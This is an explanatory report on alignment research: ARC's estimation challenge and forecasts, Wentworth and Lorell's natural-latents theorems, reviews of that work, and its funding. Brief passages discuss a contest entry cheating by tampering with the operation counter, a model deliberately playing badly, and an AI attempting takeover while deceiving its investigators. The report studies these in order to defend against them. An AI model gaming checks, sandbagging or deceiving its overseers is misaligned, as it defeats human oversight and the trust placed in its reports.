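In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on the algorithms for random networks. Contestants write a program that estimates the average output of a random network from its weights within a compute limit. The first networks are 256 wide and have eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's own method begins to do worse than sampling. The rounds after the warm-up offer at least $100,000 in total. Some prizes will go to the most accurate programs and others to the ideas ARC likes best.

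Any method is allowed, including sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's belief that the best possible method avoids sampling. Unlike the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge, it has a numerical score, so ARC's researchers don't have to judge every entry by argument. However, ARC warned that a program could cheat by tampering with the tool that counts its operations.

The only later post on ARC's blog is Winer's essay, which contains no results. ARC has not yet said on the blog whether contestants improved on its algorithms or whether the winning programs still relied on sampling.

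### Christiano's return and his odds

When Christiano returned as ARC's executive director, Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano planned to focus mainly on ARC's research for the next six months while still spending some time advising governments and AI developers. ARC expected to grow quickly and was hiring someone to automate more of its research.

To meet the goals to which Christiano gives about a 10 percent chance, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data. It would also have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano believes success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from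 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

He thinks a failure could become clear within six to twelve months, a period that ends in about the summer of 2027. This is the most testable forecast in ARC's record, though he doesn't name a result that would settle it. ARC gave part of a criterion in its replies to readers, where it said it is prepared to give up on any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training as models get larger. The small trained networks are the obvious place to look for early signs.

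One reader compared the plan to a bet that P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that if a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Someone replied that the plan might well fail but had no connection to P = NP. ARC's bet is only about how hard an explanation is to find relative to the training that produced the behavior, so it does not require every hard search to become easy.

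Another reader asked why a model couldn't learn to fool the explanation, as it might learn to fool behavioral tests. ARC answered that a behavioral score depends only on what the model does on the training inputs, which the model can control. A mechanistic estimate also depends on how the model computes its answers, so it could penalize a model that would behave badly on other inputs. ARC gave the example of a chess program that sometimes decides to play badly. The program's estimated chance of winning would drop, even though the estimator would never identify that the program isn't trying. In the same way, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the takeover would also deceive the investigators.

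The most basic objection was that a complete account of a network's calculations would not show which of them matter for alignment. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on what the person wanted and on facts outside the model. ARC is working on quantities with exact definitions, such as accuracy on a known task, and plans to move on to things people can observe. A further step would cover facts people care about but cannot define exactly, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. ARC hopes to identify such a fact as the usual cause of what the cameras show, but admits that this is "far from a complete story."

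## Natural latents, the main theorem of the natural abstractions agenda

ARC has put off the question of how to pick out the things people care about, such as a diamond, from everything a network computes. Wentworth and Lorell start with that question. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it, that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. To test this hypothesis, he hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard form.

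If the hypothesis is true, developers could align an AI in three steps, which *The pointer resolution problem* lists before criticizing them:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it should aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that part so that its goal is the concept from step 1.

Rewiring means giving a search process a different goal, as a programmer could do by making a chess program search for the fastest way to lose instead of for checkmate. The plan assumes that advanced AI systems also have a search process separable from its goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the AI's goal must use the concept directly. An AI that only knows what people mean by "harm" could predict their complaints without trying to avoid harm.

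The way children learn words is some evidence for the hypothesis. A child can learn "dog" after someone points at one to five dogs. There are about 2^8,000,000 possible images of one megabyte, and a learner who considered every way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need roughly that many labeled examples. The child must therefore have grouped dogs together before hearing the word, in much the same way as the adult groups them.

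But similar behavior doesn't guarantee similar concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. They wanted to prove under what conditions one model's concepts must still be present in the other.

### What survives over a distance

For a gas in a box, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay useful for long. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth tries to explain why so few quantities stay useful in systems in general.

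In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Suppose one word is either "dish" or "fish", and each player mishears it 10 percent of the time. The tenth player to hear it has a 55 percent chance of getting the right word, and the twentieth has a 50.6 percent chance, barely better than guessing. But if every player repeats the right number of words, the last one still knows how many words the original message had.

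Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on. The mutual information between two messages is the amount that one reveals about the other, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The argument then has four steps:

1. Each player hears only the previous message, so no step can add information about M₀.
2. The information can't fall below zero.
3. An amount that never rises and can't fall below zero must settle at some level. Far down the line, each step therefore loses almost nothing.
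4. If the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses nothing at all, there are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) every time. This common value contains everything that either message reveals about M₀.

Information can travel far only if nearly every step preserves it almost perfectly. In the game, f and g count the words. For the gas, the "messages" are the states of all the molecules at successive times, and f and g calculate the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

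The conserved quantity can emerge gradually. If you cut a string to match another, with a typical error of 1 millimeter, then copy the copy, and so on, the string is typically off by 10 centimeters after 10,000 rounds. If you instead cut two copies of every string in each round, the errors partly cancel, and the average length of the newest strings stays within about 1 millimeter of the original after any number of rounds. Individual strings still drift, but the average typically changes less with each round, so it gets closer to being conserved.

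The theorem doesn't guarantee that the conserved quantity is simple. According to *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a step loses no information about M₀ exactly when the messages before and after it always give the same probabilities for M₀. The list of those probabilities is therefore always a valid choice for the conserved quantity. A reader of Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological" because it allows this choice and gives no general method for finding a quantity as convenient as temperature.

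By May 2023 the theorem had been Wentworth's main foundation for about a year and a half, according to *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023). He and Lorell then developed natural latents, which don't require an endless chain of messages and still work when their conditions hold only approximately.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model of the world that you infer rather than observe. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that even a particular ball is a latent. Your eyes detect patches of light, and your mind infers the ball from them.

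*Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines contain everything the two pictures have in common and nothing else.

For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, the conditions are:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. As a formula, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
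- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Mediation ensures that it includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

For two distant chunks of a gas at a known pressure, the temperature is very nearly a natural latent. It is redundant, because you can measure it in either chunk, and it mediates, because once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the positions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. Whether the gas is above 50°C is also redundant, but it does not mediate. If you know only that the gas is above 50°C, you can still learn from one chunk whether the other is at 60 or 90. The position and speed of every molecule in one chunk do mediate, but they are not redundant, because you can't work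 them out from the other chunk.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem says that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, Λ′ equals f₁(X₁) and also equals f₂(X₂).
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
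3. Both of these are Λ′. Once you know Λ, therefore, Λ′ is independent of itself.
4. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Λ therefore leaves only one possible value for Λ′.

Suppose knowing Λ still left a 50 percent chance that the gas was above 50°C. If the two chunks were independent given Λ, their temperatures would fall on opposite sides of 50°C half the time. This never happens, so Λ must already determine whether the gas is above 50°C.

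A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

These properties give minds a reason to use natural latents. A mind with limited memory needs the smallest summary that still lets it predict one part of the world from another. People who have seen different dogs can agree on what "dog" means only if the concept doesn't depend on which dogs they saw. A single dog might be atypical, with three legs for example, so *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses large random groups of dogs as the parts and what dogs are generally like as the latent.

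However, this reasoning is informal, and according to the post, the argument about memory doesn't fit its own example of dogs. The general properties of dogs include their shared genome, about 1.2 gigabytes of data that nobody memorizes. The theorem doesn't prove that minds will use natural latents.

### Translation between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same world. They assign the same probabilities to the two variables X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, without knowing anything else about his model, if and only if her latent is natural.

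If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and the central theorem applies to any mediator Bob might use. Conversely, if Alice has her guarantee, it must cover the case where Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ counts as a mediator because once Bob knows X₁, learning it again tells him nothing new about X₂. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. This makes her latent redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

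For example, Alice might describe a gas by its temperature, while Bob tracks every molecule between the two chunks. Bob's list determines the temperature, but Alice can't reconstruct the list from it. If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI with strange internal concepts, the theorem implies that a natural human concept can be recovered from the AI's variables. This is the mathematical support for step 1 of the plan.

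The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same two parts and make exactly the same predictions about them. This limits its use for alignment, because an AI more capable than people will predict some things better than they do. The theorem still covers the observations on which the AI and people agree. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* also warns that natural latents are specific to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed text, not the physical world.

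People also care about facts that their observations don't determine. In ARC's vault example, the camera images can't determine where the diamond is, so its location is not a natural latent over those images.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has to tolerate small errors. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Y once you know X. For example, a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has an uncertainty of 0.08 bits.

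The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once you know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof that uses only standard facts about information. Suppose you know Λ and want to know Λ′. Your uncertainty about Λ′ is the information X₁ would provide about it, plus the uncertainty that would remain after you learned X₁, which is at most ε_red bits. Because X₂ determines all but ε_red bits of Λ′, X₁ can provide at most ε_red more bits about Λ′ than about X₂. It provides ε_med bits about X₂, so your original uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

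In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If Λ is the bias, mediation holds exactly, because once Carol knows the bias, she can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first.

Redundancy holds approximately. If a batch has 620 heads, the bias is probably between 0.59 and 0.65, and the other batch will give nearly the same range. One batch gives Carol about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second adds about half a bit.

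To test the bound, Wentworth and Lorell let Λ′ be the majority result of the first batch, which is "heads" if at least 500 flips land heads. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A coin with a bias of 0.6 gives 600 heads per batch, plus or minus about 15, so both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. Only biases within about 0.03 of 0.5 leave much doubt, and these make up about 6 percent of the possibilities. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

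The bias itself fits the strict definition only approximately, because no batch can determine it exactly. Wentworth uses a similar example with a die in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), and claims the two conditions only "to reasonable precision". If Carol rounds the bias to ten decimal places, the rounded value still mediates, but no batch reveals the last digits. If she records only whether the coin favors heads, she can nearly always learn this from either batch, but the record doesn't mediate. Coins with biases of 0.55 and 0.95 both favor heads, so she can still learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 950 heads in the first. Any rounding in between leaves some error in both conditions.

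The March 2025 version of the paper had a weaker redundancy condition that suits the unrounded bias better. It required only that leaving out any one part lose no information about the latent. With this weaker condition, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that the two agents' latents are related only through the observations. The later version drops this assumption and has a simpler theorem, but fewer latents meet its condition exactly.

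### Cases where the conditions fail

If each batch is a single flip, no useful natural latent exists. When every bias is equally likely, two flips match two-thirds of the time, so they are correlated. The bias mediates between them, but one flip gives very little information about the bias.

No other variable works either. Redundancy requires a single flip to determine the variable, so it could only be the result of that flip or a constant. The result of the first flip fails because the second flip predicts it correctly only two-thirds of the time. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't explain why the flips tend to match. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a similar argument for three flips.

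Replacing the bias with the total number of heads also fails, and this failure is easier to overlook because dividing the total by the number of flips gives an excellent estimate of the bias. Suppose Carol's batches have 620 and 607 heads, for a total of 1,227 out of 2,000 flips. Anyone who knows the total and the first batch can subtract 620 from 1,227 and get the second batch's count exactly, so the total doesn't mediate. Neither batch alone reveals the total, so it isn't redundant either. The last digits of the total contain details about particular flips, which the bias does not. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes a similar case and says that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

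Even when both conditions nearly hold, the proven bound on the error in the theorem's conclusion grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two groups of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part.

### What the theorem leaves out

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, so there may not be one when only some of the parts share a piece of information. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each write a letter containing the same family news. Ann and Ben also include the same account of a trip, and the rest of each letter is unique. The family news is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because even if you know the news, you can still learn from Ann's letter what Ben wrote about the trip. The three letters therefore have no natural latent.

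Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) can handle this case. Ordinary compression might store the three letters in one 75-line file, and a reader would have to unpack the whole file to read Cara's 30 lines. Condensation stores the family news, the trip and each writer's own lines separately, so a reader of Cara's letter retrieves only its 30 lines. *Condensation and relevance* describes this as sorting information into "discrete droplets". Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, notes that the theory's goals and methods resemble Wentworth's.

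Eisenstat scores ways of sorting information into pieces. For every group of observations, the score compares how much a reader must retrieve with the minimum that could suffice. If two agents both achieve perfect scores, their concepts match, as long as each piece is compared together with the more widely shared pieces that bear on the same observations. Natural latents are the simple case with only one shared piece. Eisenstat's theorem makes it hard to defend calling natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, a description that *The Plan* suggests is reasonable.

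Neither theory easily covers concepts that you can't recognize from a small part of the thing. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that you can't recognize a dog from one of its atoms. One of the researchers agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. The weaker condition, which requires only that you can recognize the dog with any one atom removed, isn't right either, since you could remove far more than one atom and still recognize it. The researcher wanted a condition based on whether most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms are enough to recognize the dog, but the obvious version fails because someone could encode a message so that you can read it from any 2 percent of the parts but learn nothing from a smaller share.

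In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists further gaps. The theorem identifies which information matters, but not how a mind will represent it. A temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit and an encrypted copy of it are all equally good natural latents, because each determines the others. A researcher searching a network would need to know which form to look for. Wentworth also doesn't know whether the natural format for high-level descriptions in general is boxes joined by lines, as in circuit diagrams and many other technical drawings.

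The theorem also provides little information about the laws that connect natural latents. It can pick out the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but it doesn't show that halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure. It also doesn't provide a way to go from a summary back to the details. To generate a realistic small region of gas from its temperature, you would first need realistic molecules along the region's boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to produce those.

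The largest gap concerns trained networks. Natural latents came from studying physical systems, and Wentworth says he and Lorell understand much less about how a network stores what it learns about such systems. They want a rule for how patterns in the training data end up in the network, even when nobody knows the patterns beforehand. Researchers could then look inside a network to discover which abstractions the world contains. Wentworth thinks singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn from data, will probably be necessary for this, but it isn't enough by itself. By the end of 2025 he and Lorell were focused mainly on finding a way to make further progress, and they didn't yet know what it would look like.

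## Forecasts, tests and criticism of the natural abstractions agenda

Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents carry over from one agent to another, but no theorem can show that real minds use them. In April 2021, years before he had the theorem, Wentworth began a project to test by experiment whether they do. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the project, which was to take at least six months and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

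### The 2021 test project

Wentworth matched each of the three claims in the natural abstraction hypothesis with a kind of experiment:

1. To check that a short summary covers everything that matters far away, simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information reaches its distant parts.
2. To check that these summaries are the concepts people use, see whether people recognize the summaries that come out of the simulation.
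3. To check that many kinds of minds learn the same summaries, train a network on a simulated world whose abstractions you already know, and look for them inside the network.

All three required a program that could compute the summaries. His progress report of September 2021, a second post titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, explains why he didn't get one. The direct method has to average over every possible state of whatever lies between the two parts of the system. This is a #P-complete counting problem, the kind that was also an obstacle to ARC's ideal estimator. The answer can also be too long to write down. If a chair contains 100 small patches of wood and each can be in one of two states, a full table of their probabilities has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

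Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. He hoped to treat other systems as approximately linear over small regions and then move quickly between experiment and theory. The plan failed on chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they outweigh almost everything else.

Two simple rules show the difficulty. The first doubles a number at every step, and the second also drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the two rules are identical. Suppose you know the starting number is 0.120 to the nearest thousandth. After ten steps the first rule gives about 122.9, give or take half a unit, which is still a good prediction, but the second could give any fraction between 0 and 1. The information disappears because the second rule keeps returning numbers to the same range, and an approximation of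 the rule in one small region leaves that out.

Wentworth therefore went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". Early in the project he had found the condition under which a step in a chain loses no information, but he dropped it because it seemed to apply only to systems without randomness. Two and a half months later, he arrived at the Telephone Theorem when he realized that information passing outward through layers must approach a limit, and that the condition he had dropped describes this limit.

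In between, Wentworth spent about two months generalizing the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. The theorem is roughly that if many variables are independent once you know a short summary, their probabilities follow a formula from a particular family, which includes the bell curve. He hoped this would give him a compact way to store abstractions, but by 2023 its relevance to abstraction had become unclear.

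At the end of the six months he had not run any of the three experiments, but he felt very close to having a program that could take in a simulation and list its abstractions.

### What Wentworth forecast and what he reported

In the first edition of *The Plan*, published in December 2021, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, although his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was only 10 to 15 years. He expected to go faster than MIRI because he thought it had asked the wrong questions. MIRI wanted to design a machine with provable guarantees, whereas he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats and markets, which supply data for testing a theory. He would have treated the tiling problem, for example, as a first model of evolution, by describing a thing that copies itself, allowing errors in the copies, and comparing the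 result with biology.

| Forecast or aim | What he reported later |
|---|---|
| *The Plan*, 2021: efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | 2022: this "basically didn't happen" |
| 2021: within about five years, alignment researchers have a general roadmap and set of tools | 2022: on schedule or slightly early. 2024: hope largely given up |
| 2021: better than even odds that the plan works in time | 2022: slightly more optimistic. 2024: definitely below 50 percent |
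| *The Plan*, 2022: eight years for the whole plan by his private estimate, with seven left | 2024: he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track |
| 2022: a 40 percent chance that within one to two years the field mainly works on decoding networks' internal language | 2024: he no longer counts on the field and expects to do more of the work himself |
| *The Plan*, 2023: a simple product based on an image generator, if tests go well | 2024: the attempt was "a pretty major mistake" |

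Only the forecast about algorithms had both a date and a definite result, and it failed. Wentworth withdrew his forecast about the field two years before its deadline. His record on AI in general is mixed too. In the 2024 edition of *The Plan* he guessed that the excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 was overblown, and thought that, if so, an AI winter (a slump in interest and funding) was likely within about a year. No slump followed. But he reported his misses openly, and wrote that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected of two people in 2020.

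In 2022 Wentworth wrote that his theory was advancing faster than he had expected and its application more slowly. He said this pattern can be a warning that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

His experiments give more reason for worry. He and another researcher tried to compute the abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and basically failed. He had also looked for a simple probabilistic model of the world inside biologists' equations for how *E. coli* bacteria move toward food. The search was extremely unstable numerically because his definition didn't specify a unique model. He concluded that the definition omitted constraints people rely on when they recognize something as an agent.

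One 2022 experiment did work quite well, according to *The Plan*. It changed a "local" abstraction in a small network that generates handwritten digits, to test whether things in the image moved in any natural way at all.

In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell set a higher standard. They spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on a standard image generator that would let a user, for instance, move one person's head. They took the easiest shortcut at every turn and hoped that even a failure would be informative. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth told a reader of *The Plan* that it had succeeded about as well as the work on digits. They learned little from it. With so many shortcuts, the failure could be due to the theory or to how they applied it. Several weeks on fluid mechanics, where a good theory of abstraction could let simulations run with far less compute,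 also produced nothing notable.

A lack of computing power does not seem to have slowed the work. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that running an experiment and exploring its results takes him days or at most a couple of weeks, far less time than a round of theory, so he spends most of his time waiting for the next idea. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, he was still waiting for an idea that would take the theory beyond natural latents.

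### The 2023 review and Wentworth's answers

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the agenda in March 2023, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood it. Wentworth had mostly sketched his proofs informally, so Chan wrote out the proof of the Telephone Theorem in full, and Lang did the same for the generalized theorem from statistics, apart from some technical conditions. The three reviewers also criticized the theory, the lack of tests and the link to alignment.

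"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" found that several important claims had no proof. For example, Wentworth had assumed that information that survives over a distance always fits into a short summary. The Telephone Theorem only shows that such information is passed along intact, and it could still be long, like a thousand-page book that everyone copies perfectly. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics that may not hold in general.

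He also accepted that the theorems described infinite systems, while people form abstractions of finite ones, and that the theorems did not cover how a mind would represent an abstraction. Natural latents, which he presented later that year, dealt with the first point. The question about representation was still open at the end of 2025.

Wentworth rejected the objection that his definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. He thought it natural to divide the world into small local patches, because in physics things mostly affect their neighbors. The reviewers weren't convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from that center. This description is sensible even though the center depends on every particle.

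The reviewers were most worried about the lack of evidence. Wentworth regarded his hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, yet nearly two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major test. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, but that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment would measure the right thing. This was a reasonable answer in 2023, since a badly chosen measure can mislead. But it would excuse any delay, so it becomes less convincing over time, and two and a half years later he still had no major test to report.

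He defended his informal style in a similar way. He thought that making a definition precise is wasted effort if it is the wrong definition, and that universities reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. The reviewers sympathized, but they believed that more precision would get him to true results sooner, and that his way of arguing would suit very few other people in the long run.

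They also doubted that interpreting a network requires a theory of abstraction. People usually understand a network's inputs, so if they can work out how the network transforms them, they can test guesses about what its internal numbers mean. Wentworth replied that researchers can already see every calculation in a network, so if that and an intuitive grasp of the inputs were enough, interpretation would be a solved problem. He thought interpretation had worked only for small, simple parts, such as those that detect edges in an image.

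Nate Soares of MIRI also reviewed some of Wentworth's research in 2023 and found a problem in one of his technical claims. Earlier attempts to make the point in the abstract had failed, and Wentworth changed his mind during their conversation only after Soares had worked the claim into a clear form. Checking informal theory can therefore take a lot of work, even for an expert who can talk to its inventor. Soares had the impression that other claims about natural abstractions have similar problems, though he said he had not worked through those nearly as clearly.

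Readers of the 2025 edition of *The Plan* raised a more basic complaint, that Wentworth moves too quickly from a few examples to a general theory. One said that natural latents lump together things as different as a particular rigid object and a category such as "tree", a distinction taught in introductory linguistics courses. Another thought the theory clarifies some extremely simple cases, but compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The same reader thought Wentworth was very likely among the ten people who best understand alignment, so the objection is to the idea that one theory could cover the subject.

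### Whether natural concepts would be enough

Wentworth has given a probability of at least 85 percent that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less certain that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. One reader of the 2025 post doubted that concepts such as love and humor, which depend on how human minds work, would come naturally to an AI.

Even a natural concept might be too vague to use as a goal. A reader of the 2022 edition of *The Plan* pointed out that an AI can understand "tree" perfectly well even if it is unclear whether a palm is a tree, and suspected that safety depends on such borderline cases. Wentworth answered that a concept is a cluster of similar things, described by its center and spread rather than by a boundary. The reader replied that the center and spread also shift with the training data, which changes how an AI would treat borderline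 cases.

In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that small errors in a goal do little harm if they are small everywhere. Let U(x) be the true value of a plan x and V(x) the AI's version of that value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The AI picks the plan x* with the highest V, while the best plan for people is y. Then

U(x*) ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If values run from 0 to 100 and the AI's version is never off by more than 1, people lose at most 2 points. His example of a goal that fails this condition is the Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails, so it made huge numbers of useless tacks. The inequality is correct, but its assumption is open to doubt, because a powerful AI considers many strange plans and nobody knows whether its concepts would stay close to human ones for all of them.

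One reader objected to the last step of the plan, giving the AI's search process a new goal, by comparing it to editing a person's brain. Suppose you could edit the brain of someone who will spend 50 years alone on a well-stocked island so that they work on one hard algebra problem. Eventually, they will wonder why the problem matters. You can't simply remove such doubts, because a good mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. The reader expected an AI's values to be spread through its mind in a similarly messy way.

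Another reader replied that people can easily work out how they would pursue goals they don't have, so the ability to plan must be partly separate from the goals it serves. The first reader agreed that an edit might work for ten minutes, and after a few hours' thought became somewhat more optimistic about longer periods. The plan requires the edit to last while the AI grows more capable, and the theory of natural latents doesn't show that it would.

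### Evidence from other researchers' networks

Other researchers have compared what different networks learn, usually without reference to Wentworth's theory. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the results mixed. Image classifiers often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes develop similar components that continue repeated patterns. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, learned concepts that human players use.

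Other experiments found differences between networks. In 2015 Li and colleagues found that some features learned by one image network do not appear in others. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra. Even when the networks had the same design and saw the data in the same order, they learned different representations, and in a different order.

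The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full-time. It lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and two colleagues, among the agenda's outputs. They propose that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on similar internal representations. This resembles Wentworth's third claim, but their paper came from a different line of work and does not depend on his theorems.

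None of these results settles the hypothesis. As Chan, Lang and Jenner state it, minds learn subsets of a common set of abstractions, so two networks can differ because each has learned a different subset. Two networks may also hold the same information in different forms, which a comparison of their internal numbers could miss. Similarity is also ambiguous, because two language models that share a human concept may have learned it from text that people wrote rather than from the world the text describes.

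For this reason Wentworth prefers to study networks that generate images. In the discussion of the 2024 edition of *The Plan*, he argued that we can learn little about actual people and dogs from a link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model, and more from a link between their shapes in an image. A reader answered that images are messier, since a chair looks different from every angle, whereas text is already expressed in the concepts people think in. Wentworth replied that the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things he wants to understand.

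His theory could not have predicted the outcomes of the experiments in detail, because it doesn't cover how networks store what they learn or which abstractions they can learn. He hopes singular learning theory will help with this, but in its basic form it describes an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, while real training changes the weights in small steps. A reader of *The Plan* argues that this difference matters a great deal, because training will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that is useless until all of them are in place. But if each group of 50 parts improves the score a little, training can build the solution group by group. What a network learns would then depend on the path training takes as well as on the world it learns about.

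Wentworth now proposes to train several kinds of networks on images or video of physical systems and look for what their representations have in common. He would use the networks to discover abstractions. The proposal is similar to the third experiment he designed in April 2021, except that the earlier experiment was to begin with a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew.

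## Whether more researchers would have gone faster

All three programs have been slow. MIRI closed its agent foundations team partly for that reason, ARC still cannot explain a network with 432 weights, and Wentworth and Lorell are looking for an idea that would take them beyond natural latents. More researchers might have helped, depending on how small the groups were and what they lacked.

### What went into the three programs

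The yearly expenses in MIRI's charity filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, add up to about $50.1 million for 2013 through 2024. That covers everything MIRI did, including its undisclosed research and later policy work. MIRI had 32 employees of all kinds in 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that compiles tax data.

MIRI produced its best-known theorems for much less money. It spent about $5.1 million from 2013 through 2016, when its researchers worked on tiling, FairBot, corrigibility and logical induction. Total pay in 2016 was about $950,000, and the paid officers listed in that year's filing earned between $70,000 and $122,000. At those rates, MIRI had the equivalent of about 8 to 13 full-time people, including managers.

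ARC had 8 employees in 2022 and spent $1.4 million, according to Intellispect. A year later its tax filing showed 28 employees and $6.3 million in expenses, but the theory team had hired only two people. Most of the growth was in a team that tested AI companies' models before release. That team became a separate nonprofit, METR, and ARC's grant records list $4.55 million transferred to METR in the split. In 2024 METR spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, more than both teams together had spent in 2023.

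ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. An ARC job posting offers most people $150,000 to $400,000 a year, so five salaries would total $0.75 million to $2 million. The survey entry *Heuristic explanations* puts the work on ARC's agenda at the equivalent of one to ten full-time people, and *Natural abstractions* gives the same range for Wentworth and Lorell's agenda.

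For comparison, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time workers are doing "iterative alignment", which means adjusting existing models by optimizing their output. Most of them work at AI companies.

| Program | People | Money | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations at MIRI, 2013 to mid-2024 | About 8–13 staff in 2016, 32 in 2022 | $50.1 million, 2013–2024 | Figures cover all of MIRI's work, and the share for theory is unknown |
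| ARC's theory work, since 2021 | 5 full-time researchers in 2026 | $7.7 million, 2022–2023 | Money includes the team that became METR |
| Natural abstractions, since 2021 | 1–10, chiefly Wentworth and Lorell | Unknown | Headcount is a rough outside estimate |
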